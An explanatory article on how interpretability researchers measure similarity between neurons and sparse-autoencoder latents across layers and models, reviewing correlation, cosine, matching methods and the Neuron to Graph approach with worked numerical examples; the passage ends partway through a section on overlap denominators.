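# Finding Similar Neurons and Matching Features Across the Layers of a Language Model

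## What it means for two neurons to be alike

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens can be whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network gets from the text to its prediction. Many of them start with a single neuron, a small unit in the network that produces one number for each token. Some neurons, for example, produce large numbers on medical text and numbers near zero elsewhere. A researcher who finds one will soon want to know whether the model has others like it, in the same layer or a later one, and whether they do the same job.

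In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) count 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model built to the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI published in 2019. Those neurons form nearly five billion pairs, too many to compare by eye, so the search needs a numerical measure of how alike two neurons are. There are several candidate measures because "alike" has several meanings, which are easier to tell apart with a picture of what a neuron does.

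### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Small models use hundreds of numbers per token, and large ones can use tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

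Each part computes a change and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and is the only way for a later layer to access what an earlier layer computed. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

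The neurons sit inside the feed-forward part, and there are typically four times as many of them in each layer as there are numbers in the residual stream. Write x for the token's vector as it enters the feed-forward part. A neuron does two things with it:

a = f(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream = a × w_out

Here w_in is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and the dot product w_in · x is large when x points in roughly the direction of w_in. The bias b shifts the threshold. The function f is nonlinear; the simplest version, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is said to "fire" on a token when a is well above zero. The neuron then adds its output direction w_out, scaled by a, to the stream. The direction it reads, w_in, and the direction it writes, w_out, can be unrelated.

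*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes the pair as a key and a value. In its example, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value favours "while" as the next word. The feed-forward part outputs the sum of all the values, each weighted by its activation, plus a constant.

Many newer models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two reading directions and one output direction (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). The neuron computes a dot product with each reading direction, passes one result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other. Because the other dot product can have either sign, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When the activation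 is negative, the neuron subtracts its output direction from the residual stream.

### Why a single neuron is hard to interpret

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this is inside a quotation". Some neurons come close to representing a single feature, but many represent several, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

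The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the idea that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, meaning that when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears faintly present.

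Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h gives the first feature, and the positive part of −h gives the second. This works when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel to zero and both readings are wrong. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, this error occurs on one token in ten thousand. Saving a dimension is then worth the occasional error, and the tradeoff improves as the features become rarer.

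An example with three features and two neurons shows how polysemantic neurons arise. Shi and colleagues place the three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the first direction lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's value is 1 when the first feature is present and −½ when either of the others is, so it helps represent all three features and isn't dedicated to any one of them.

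A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each. The demonstrations in *Toy Models of Superposition* also come from very small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real models.

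Finding similar neurons is difficult in the same way under either explanation. A neuron with four functions can resemble one neuron in its first function and a different neuron in its second, but a single similarity score averages over all four. A feature spread over twenty neurons may have a perfect counterpart spread over twenty neurons in another layer, even though no two individual neurons look much alike.

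### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Hence the attempt to find better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train, after the language model is finished, to rewrite the model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed it as a way to undo superposition. In its general form it has two steps:

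h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list h, and the decoder computes an approximation x̂ of x from h. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of h, and the penalty drives most of those entries to zero. A heavier penalty leaves fewer directions active per token and makes the reconstruction worse. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. With their usual settings, an SAE for a model with 512 numbers per token has 32,768 entries in h, of which at most 32 are nonzero for any token.

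Each entry of h, together with its weights, is a latent. Like a neuron, it has an activation on every token, a direction it detects (its row of W_enc) and a direction it writes (its column of W_dec). Cunningham and colleagues forced the two directions to be equal because they expected whatever detects a feature to also define it. Lawson and colleagues let training set them separately, so two latents can write similar directions but detect different ones.

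Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish a latent, which is a component produced by training, from a feature, which is the property of the model that the latent may or may not capture. Not everyone accepts that latents are much of an improvement, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows.

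A more basic difference is that a neuron is part of the model, while a latent is part of a description of the model. A latent contributes to the reconstruction x̂, which doesn't affect the model's computation unless a researcher inserts it. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), researchers usually train SAEs on a layer's attention output, its feed-forward output, or the residual stream. They generally train a separate SAE for each layer, so latent 300 in layer 5 has no built-in connection to latent 300 in layer 6.

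### Three senses of "similar"

Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent. Two units can be alike in three ways: they can have similar activations, write similar directions, or have similar effects on the model's output when removed.

Two neurons may be alike in that they fire on the same tokens. This is called activation similarity, and measuring it requires only running the model over some text and recording the neurons' activations.

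Two neurons may be alike in that they write in the same direction. For latents, the usual measure is the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors, and one can compare neurons' output directions the same way. This doesn't require running the model on any text, because the directions are fixed once training ends.

Two units may also be alike in that removing either one changes the model's output in the same way. To test this, a researcher sets one unit's contribution to zero (ablation), runs the rest of the model and records how the next-token scores change. Repeating this for the other unit and comparing the changes gives their effect similarity. This measure takes the most computation of the three, because each unit needs its own runs of the model.

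These measures can disagree. Suppose two neurons both raise the score of a closing bracket, one in Python code and the other in footnotes. They write nearly the same direction but hardly ever fire together. Or suppose two neurons both fire on "Barack", but one raises the score of "Obama" and the other marks the passage as being about politics. Their activations match, but removing the first would spoil a prediction that the second barely affects. Later layers may also ignore a direction altogether or respond in the same way to two different ones. Suvorikova and colleagues define all three measures exactly and prove that activation similarity can be perfect when decoder similarity is zero, and the reverse.

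Most methods for finding similar units use one of the two measures that need little compute, but people usually want to know something closer to what the compute-intensive measure captures.

### Correlation and cosine

Suppose that three neurons have these activations on a text of six tokens.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
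| C | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine treats each row as a vector and measures the angle between two of them. Multiply the rows token by token, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two rows:

cos(u, v) = Σ uₜvₜ / (√Σuₜ² × √Σvₜ²)

The cosine is 1 when one row is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two neurons never fire on the same token. For A and B, the products add up to 8 + 2 = 10. The lengths are √20 and √5, which multiply to 10, so the cosine is 10/10 = 1.

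The Pearson correlation does the same sum after subtracting each row's own average, written ū and v̄:

r(u, v) = Σ (uₜ − ū)(vₜ − v̄) / (√Σ(uₜ − ū)² × √Σ(vₜ − v̄)²)

So it asks whether the two neurons go above and below their usual levels together. For A and B it is 1 as well.

B's activations are half the size of A's, but this doesn't affect either measure, and mostly it shouldn't. Halving a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while doubling its output direction leaves its contribution unchanged, so the size of an activation means little without the size of the output direction. If A and B had output directions of equal length, however, B would add only half as much to the stream, and neither measure would reflect the difference.

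A and C are the more instructive pair. Both peak on token 3, with the same value. Someone who looked only at each neuron's top token would call them the same neuron. But A's other response is on token 6, where C is silent, and C's is on token 1, where A is silent. Only token 3 contributes to the cosine, which is 16 / (√20 × 5) = 0.72. For the correlation, the averages are 1 for A and 7/6 for C, the sum on top comes to 9 and the product underneath to 15.35, which gives 0.59. (A coarser family of methods drops the numbers and counts the tokens that two neurons share.)

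The gap between the cosine of 0.72 and the correlation of 0.59 is partly a product of the short text. If we add 594 tokens on which both neurons are silent, the cosine stays at 0.716 but the correlation rises to 0.715, because both averages are now close to zero. The two measures therefore nearly coincide for units that are silent on most tokens. They differ for a neuron whose resting value isn't zero. If we add 1 to every entry of A, the new row has a correlation of 1 with the old one but a cosine of only 0.94. Gurnee and colleagues use the Pearson correlation for neurons, while Suvorikova and colleagues define activation similarity for latents without subtracting the averages, which makes it a cosine, so a threshold from one paper can't be applied directly to the other.

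"Cosine similarity" in a paper may compare neurons' activations, with one entry per token, or their directions, with one entry per coordinate of the residual stream, and these measure different things. The sign of a correlation can also mislead. In a gated neuron, reversing both the reading direction that sets the sign and the output direction leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. The activations of the original and reversed neurons would have a correlation of −1, even though the two neurons make identical contributions.

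### What changes when the units are in different layers

Neurons in the same layer all compute at the same time from the same residual stream, so none of them can affect another. If two of them fire together, it's because both respond to something already in the stream.

A neuron can directly affect neurons in later layers. Its output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and a later neuron may read from exactly that direction. The strength of this direct link is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output direction and the later neuron's input direction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls such products virtual weights. A correlation of 0.9 between a neuron in layer 3 and one in layer 8 therefore has at least two possible explanations, which the correlation alone can't distinguish. The layer 8 neuron may fire because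 the layer 3 neuron did, which would make them successive steps of one computation. Or both may respond to something that layer 1 wrote, in which case either would still fire without the other.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, point out that the extreme case of similarity between latents in different layers is duplication, probably because a direction passes along the residual stream unchanged and each layer's SAE learns it again. Two such latents match almost perfectly but describe only one thing in the model, whereas two correlated neurons are separate parts of it. Balcells and colleagues think it more likely than not that the later of two correlated latents fires because of the earlier one, but they make clear that correlation can't establish this.

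Every layer of a model reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so a direction in layer 3 and a direction in layer 8 have the same coordinates, and one can compute their cosine. But a given direction may not mean the same thing five layers later. Lawson and colleagues note that the residual stream's basis, the way it lays out information over its coordinates, isn't fixed from layer to layer, and in part of their work they apply a learned correction for each layer before making comparisons.

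Two separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. If you rotate a model's entire residual stream and adjust every weight that touches it, the model behaves identically, so there is no reason for the coordinates of two training runs to line up. The raw cosine between a direction in one model and a direction in the other is therefore meaningless. The remaining option is to run both models on the same text and compare which neurons fire.

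## Correlating single neurons, 2015 to 2020

Researchers compared units across separately trained networks on images before they tried it on text. Networks trained from different random seeds usually reach about the same accuracy, and in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether these networks also learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers based on AlexNet on the same photographs, changing only the seed. The networks ranked the correct label first on 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images.

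Researchers who train copies of a network in parallel can't simply average the copies' weights. Li and colleagues suggested that pairing corresponding units before averaging might help. They also suggested merging several networks and deleting the duplicate units.

The units in AlexNet's early layers are filters. Each filter scans the image for one pattern and produces an activation at every position. The order of the filters within a layer is arbitrary, so filter 12 in one network need not match filter 12 in another. To match the filters, Li and colleagues ran the networks on the validation images and computed the Pearson correlation between every filter in a layer of one network and every filter in the same layer of another. They didn't compare filters in different layers.

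### Best partners and one-to-one matching

There are two ways to get from a table of correlations to a list of pairs. Suppose that network A and network B have two filters each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Best-partner search takes the highest number in each row, so A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and B2 is left unmatched. One-to-one matching gives every filter exactly one partner and maximizes the total correlation. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves B2 for A2, for a total of 1.10. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so this is the one-to-one matching, even though A1 correlates best with B1. A real layer has too many possible pairings to try them all, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly.

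Li and colleagues got the same pair from both methods for most filters that had a close counterpart. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. They suggested this could happen if, for example, one network used six filters to represent human faces and the other used five. Five of the six would then have reasonable matches, but the sixth would be paired with a filter that has almost nothing to do with faces. A bad one-to-one match can therefore occur simply because the two networks use different numbers of filters to represent the same thing.

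Good partners were scarcer after the first layer. The share of filters with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The choice of correlation doesn't seem to explain this. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

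A filter with no single counterpart in the other network might detect something that network never learned, or something it spreads over several filters. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues predicted each filter's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's filters, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 filters was enough to predict each target nearly as well as the whole layer could. In the first layer, the average was 4.7, with a moderate loss of accuracy (an error of 0.235, against 0.170 with no penalty).

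They concluded that in the first two layers, some filters have a single counterpart in the other network, while others correspond only as small groups. Matching groups span the same subspace, so they carry the same information but divide it up differently. In the second layer, for instance, four filters in one network and three in the other all responded to green objects. Li and colleagues couldn't settle the question for the third to fifth layers, because even unrestricted sums predicted the activations poorly, and they couldn't say why. The 92% in the fourth layer may reflect features unique to one network or a failure of the prediction method.

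Later measures extended the idea of shared subspaces. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes one called maximum matching similarity, which looks for the largest set of neurons in each network whose activations lie close to a subspace spanned by neurons of the other, rather than matching neurons in pairs.

### Ranking neurons by their best match

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, brought neuron matching to language and used it for a different purpose, to find the neurons that matter most to a translation model without labelling any text by hand. They reasoned that separately trained models learn similar properties, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another model probably does something that translation requires.

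They trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and the other three only copied English back into English. The three models in each group learned from different parts of the data. All were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers as it goes. A "neuron" here is one of the 500 numbers that the top layer of the English-reading half of the model produces for each word. It is therefore a coordinate of a layer's output, unlike the feed-forward neurons described earlier. The other language studies from these years use "neuron" in the same way.

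Each neuron i gets a score equal to its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in any of the other models:

MaxCorr(i) = max |r(i, j)|, over all neurons j in all other models

Bau and colleagues also tried a stricter score, MinCorr, which finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the lowest of those correlations. A neuron scores high on MinCorr only if every other model has a counterpart for it. In another variant, they used linear regression to predict the neuron from all 500 neurons of another model.

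To test the rankings, they set neurons to zero while a model was translating and measured the drop in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human reference translations. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. MaxCorr, MinCorr and the regression gave similar results. A fourth method ranked directions that combine many neurons, and removing just five directions lowered the score by 15 points.

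Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), an overlapping team, ran a similar test in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* Their score is the same but without the absolute value, so only positive correlations count. Erasing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. In LSTM language models, predictions also deteriorated much faster when the top-ranked neurons were erased first.

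The best-matched neurons might just be the most active ones, and erasing those would do damage whether or not they had counterparts in other models. To check this, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons of a single model by how much their activations varied, and by how far those activations were from the mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons on these lists were also in the top 50 by correlation, and erasing the most active neurons did less damage than erasing the best-matched ones. So having a counterpart in another model seems to be evidence of a neuron's importance that its activity level doesn't provide.

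However, a neuron can be important without doing the same job as its counterpart. Neither team removed a neuron from one model and its counterpart from another and compared the changes in output, as later researchers did with matched pairs.

Many of the best-matched neurons tracked the current word's position in the sentence. In the English–Spanish model that Bau and colleagues examined most closely, position accounted for 92% of the variance of the top MaxCorr neuron and more than 60% of the variance in eight of the top ten MinCorr neurons. In seven of the top ten neurons in the regression ranking, by contrast, the identity of the current word accounted for more than 80% of the variance. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, whereas a word carries many kinds of information that a model spreads over several. If so, a search for single matching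 neurons will tend to find simple features and miss more complicated ones.

### From single neurons to whole layers

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, turned the neuron score into a score for layers. They applied it to the models of the time, including the transformers BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet and several versions of ELMo, most of them recurrent. For a layer l with N neurons and another layer l′, their measure is:

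neuronsim(l, l′) = (1/N) Σₖ maxₖ′ |r(k, k′)|

Here k runs over the neurons of l and k′ over those of l′. The score matches each neuron of l with the neuron of l′ that correlates with it most strongly, then averages those correlations. Many neurons may share a match, and swapping the two layers can change the result. Wu and colleagues ran every model on the same newspaper text and used the activations from the last token of each word, which keeps the rows comparable even if two models split words differently.

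Their second measure, mixedsim, uses regression to predict each neuron of l from all the neurons of l′ instead of matching it with its best partner. It then averages the quality of the fit. They also used measures that compare whole layers rather than individual neurons.

Layers were similar by neuronsim within a model but not between models. The regression gave the highest similarities between different models. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that different architectures represent similar information but distribute it differently over their neurons, which is close to what Li and colleagues had found in the early layers of image networks. This means that GPT-2 may well contain the same information as an interesting neuron in BERT, but probably not in a single neuron.

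Models of the same family, such as GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, resembled each other more than models of different families. The effect of family is hard to separate from that of training data, because models in a family were usually trained on the same text. Wu and colleagues found that even networks with random weights resembled others of their own family more, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture alone. They made that comparison only with a measure that compares whole layers.

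Neighbouring layers were the most similar. Lower layers were more similar across architectures than higher layers were, perhaps because they are closer to the input, which is the same for every model. Wu and colleagues also subtracted a whole-layer similarity score from neuronsim to estimate how much each layer concentrates its information in individual neurons. This estimate mostly rose with depth.

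The high similarity within a model is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a transformer these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which carries over from layer to layer. If layer 5 adds little to coordinate 200, that coordinate's values before and after the layer will correlate strongly, even though the model hasn't computed anything twice. A feed-forward neuron has no such built-in match in the next layer, since each layer computes its own feed-forward activations.

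### Clusters of correlated neurons inside one model

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) examined how many of a single model's neurons were duplicates. They treated each coordinate of BERT's word embeddings and of its 12 layers' outputs as a neuron, which gave 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons, and correlated every pair over about 44,000 tokens. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest groups until the average distance between the remaining groups exceeded a threshold.

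They kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster and trained simple classifiers on those neurons for 11 tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and judging the sentiment of a sentence. With a threshold of 0.7, they kept an average of 1,488 of BERT's neurons, and average accuracy fell from 88.3% to 88.2%. The claim that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant comes from this result.

A distance of 0.7 is an absolute correlation of only 0.3. At that level, one neuron explains 9% of the variance of another, and few people would call the two duplicates. At the stricter threshold of 0.3, which requires an average correlation of at least 0.7, the clustering removed about half of the neurons.

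The classifier test is also easy to pass. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test a random subset of the same size, but they did test a single layer without clustering. On part-of-speech labelling, the 768 neurons of layer 6 reached 96.3%, and 792 neurons picked from the clusters reached 96.2%. BERT evidently has far more neurons than these tasks need, and almost any sensible selection might work.

The paper reports that 92% of XLNet's neurons can be removed, and cites this as evidence that XLNet is more redundant than BERT. But the XLNet figure is an average over only the four word-level tasks, while BERT's covers all 11. If we average XLNet's neuron counts over the same 11 tasks, the reduction is 85%, the same as BERT's.

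At the 0.3 threshold, about 95% of clusters contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. This early evidence suggests looking for similar neurons in the same or nearby layers first. However, the neurons here were coordinates of layer outputs, so some clusters that span adjacent layers may consist of one coordinate carried forward by the residual stream.

### How high a score chance alone can produce

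A best-partner score is a maximum over many candidates, so it can be high even when there is no real match. The correlation between two unrelated neurons over T independent tokens will be near zero, with a typical size of 1/√T, or 0.1 for 100 tokens. But the highest correlation between one neuron and 10,000 unrelated candidates over those 100 tokens will be about 0.4.

More text seems to solve the problem. Over 44,000 tokens, the best of 10,000 unrelated candidates should reach a correlation of only about 0.02. In the regression, 768 unrelated neurons would also predict a target by chance, with a fit of about √(768/44,000) = 0.13.

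Many real neurons rarely fire, so the number of tokens in the text overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on five tokens out of 44,000 and is otherwise silent. Among 10,000 unrelated candidates that fire just as rarely, about six will share one of those five tokens by chance, which is enough to give a correlation of 0.2.

Two neurons can also correlate because they share a cause, such as position in the sentence, and using more text doesn't remove this correlation. If the activations of both neurons drift upwards as the sentence goes on, they will correlate, whatever else the neurons respond to. When a neuron is slightly sensitive to position, at least one of 500 candidates probably is too.

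Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured a chance level for their neuron correlations. This makes it hard to interpret absolute values such as the 0.5 that separated matched from unmatched filters. It also complicates comparisons between layers of different widths, because a wider layer has more candidate neurons, which raises the maximum correlation expected by chance. The erasure tests are more reliable because they measure translation quality, which chance correlations can't inflate. Gurnee and colleagues later estimated the chance level by repeating the search on a randomly rotated copy of the other model's activations.

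### Partners with opposite signs

Taking the absolute value of a correlation discards its sign, which matters for some kinds of neurons but not others. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English–Arabic model that was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. The neurons most strongly correlated with it had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57 in the other two English–Arabic models, and −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48 in the three English–French models. The correlations in the Russian and Chinese models were also negative. Except in the models that only copied English, all of these matching neurons were among the best predictors of tense in their own models.

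The reversed sign arises by chance in training, as it can with gated neurons. The absolute value is the right choice for finding such partners, because the signed score in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* would miss the closest match, the French neuron at −0.69.

But the absolute value hides the correlation's sign, which a researcher needs to know before using the match. Bau and colleagues could sometimes change the tense of a translation by setting a neuron's activation. Raising the activation of the Arabic model's neuron pushes the translation towards the present tense, while raising that of the matching neuron in the French model pushes it towards the past.

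For ReLU neurons, whose activations can't go below zero, a strong negative correlation means that one neuron tends to be inactive when the other fires. Such correlations are also rare. If two such neurons each fire on a fraction p of tokens, the lowest correlation they can have is −p/(1 − p), which is −1 for neurons that fire half the time but only about −0.01 for neurons that fire on one token in a hundred. For ReLU neurons that seldom fire, taking the absolute value of the correlation therefore makes almost no difference to which partner ranks as the best match.

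## Comparing neurons by the tokens that activate them, from 2022

A correlation between two neurons uses every token of a text, including the thousands on which both are inactive. To learn what a single neuron does, people usually run the model over a large amount of text and examine only the passages on which the neuron's activation was highest, looking for what they have in common. These passages are called the neuron's top-activating examples. If they all mention reptiles, the neuron probably responds to reptiles, and another neuron whose top-activating examples mention reptiles may be its counterpart.

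In 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda launched Neuroscope, a website that shows the passages that most strongly activate each neuron in 25 language models. One neuron fires on "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) explains that each neuron's page shows 20 passages of 1,024 tokens. For models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, Nanda searched 2 billion tokens. The 20 passages contain 20,480 tokens, or about one in every 100,000 searched.

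A person can easily compare two neurons by reading their pages side by side, but comparing all the neurons in a model requires a program. Raw passages are a poor input for that program because most of their tokens have nothing to do with the neuron.

### From passages to a graph

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, wrote a program that reduces the passages that activate each neuron to a small graph of tokens. They tested it on a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons, trained on the Pile. The model uses SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) found in blinded tests that models with SoLU had substantially more neurons that seemed to respond to something a person could put into words, so this was a favourable model for testing the method.

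For example, suppose a passage contains the words "by the end of the evening everyone except", and the neuron reaches its highest activation, 8, on the token "except", which is the pivot.

The program first prunes the passage. It runs the model on "except" alone, then adds the preceding tokens one at a time, from right to left, until the activation on "except" is at least half of its original value. If the original activation is 8, "except" alone gives 1 and "everyone except" gives 5, the program stops at "everyone except". It can ignore everything after "except" because the model processes text from left to right, so later tokens can't affect the activation.

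Next, it scores the context tokens. It replaces each one with a meaningless padding token and measures how far the activation on the pivot falls:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token replaced) / (activation with the token in place)

If replacing "everyone" lowers the activation from 5 to 1, its importance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The formula in *Neuron to Graph* inverts this fraction, which would give the most important tokens large negative scores. This is presumably a misprint, because an earlier version of the paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), has the formula used here. In that version, a token was considered important if its score was above 0.75.

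Twenty passages contain only a few of the phrases that could activate a neuron, so the program then searches for more. It hides each important token and uses DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, to find likely substitutes. Suppose DistilBERT predicts "everybody", "nothing" and "dinner", and the neuron's activations on "except" with these substitutes are 4, 3 and 0.5. The program keeps "everybody" and "nothing" because their activations are at least half of the pruned phrase's activation of 5. Pruning may already have halved the original activation, so the program can keep a substitute that produces only a quarter of the original activation.

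Finally, the program builds the graph. "Except" becomes an activating token, and "everyone", "everybody" and "nothing" become context tokens that lead to it. If a phrase has an unimportant token in the middle, the program inserts a placeholder that matches any token. It also stores how strongly the neuron fired on each phrase, as a fraction of its maximum. The program adds phrases from other passages to the same graph.

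One of the real graphs is for a layer 4 neuron whose context tokens include "category: reptiles" and the fragment "idae", which ends the scientific names of many animal families, such as Gekkonidae, the geckos. A neuron with several unrelated functions often has a graph in several disconnected pieces. Foote and colleagues show a graph with three pieces, one for a phrase in Dutch, one for variations on "a fun, over the top" in English, and one for a phrase in Swedish.

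### How well the graphs predict the neurons

A graph can also be used to predict when its neuron will fire. Given a new text, the program looks for an activating token and checks whether the tokens before it match one of the stored phrases. Foote and colleagues used these predictions to measure how well the graphs captured the neurons. They built each graph from ten of a neuron's 20 passages, chosen at random, and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing wherever its activation was above half its maximum.

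Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high. The baseline was a lookup table that recorded each token's highest activation in the first ten passages and ignored context.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
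| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs beat the lookup table in every layer, so the context tokens carry information. But the graphs' average F1 falls from 0.68 in layer 0 to 0.37 in layer 5, which Foote and colleagues attribute to more complex neurons in the later layers. Early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones often respond to an abstract idea that many tokens can express. Ten passages contain only some of those tokens. Later neurons also need more context on average before they fire.

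Even the layer 0 scores were measured on favourable text, because the ten test passages also come from each neuron's top 20. Foote and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that they had left out weaker activations. If a neuron also fired at 40% of its maximum on an unrelated kind of text, its score in this test would not drop.

### Sixty pairs among 170 million

With a graph for every neuron, a program can search for similar neurons without running the model again. For every pair of neurons in the model, Foote and colleagues measured the proportion of activating tokens the two had in common and the proportion of context tokens they had in common. They called two neurons similar if both proportions were above 90%.

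The model's 18,432 neurons form about 170 million pairs, of which the search found 60. Those 60 pairs contain at most 120 neurons, or 0.65% of the total. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 have identical graphs, and Foote and colleagues describe the neurons' behaviour as identical too.

Activating tokens alone wouldn't be enough to compare neurons. In DeepDecipher, a later tool that makes these graphs searchable, Garde and colleagues found eight neurons in the same six-layer model that respond to "apple". Five are about the company, two are about the fruit and one is ambiguous. The company and fruit neurons share an activating token, and only their context tokens tell them apart.

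Some shared tokens are also much better evidence of similarity than others. A search for "the" in DeepDecipher returns 1,976 neurons, so nearly two million pairs share that token in their graphs. A search for "dream" returns four neurons, which form six pairs. A plain proportion gives both tokens the same weight, so a match between two small graphs full of common words can be weaker evidence than a match between two graphs full of rare ones.

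### What "90% overlap" is a percentage of

Foote and colleagues don't specify the denominator of the proportion in the main text or the appendix. The choice of denominator makes little difference when two neurons have about the same number of tokens, but it can decide whether they match when one has many more than the other.

Suppose that neuron P has 10 activating tokens, neuron Q has 40, and all of P's tokens are among Q's. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate the overlap:

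| Measure | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens over P's tokens | 10/10 | 100% |
| Shared tokens over Q's tokens | 10/40 | 25% |
| Jaccard: shared tokens over all distinct tokens | 10/40 | 25% |

P and Q easily pass the 90% threshold if the program divides by the size of the smaller set, but they fall far below it if the program divides by the size of the larger set or uses the Jaccard measure.

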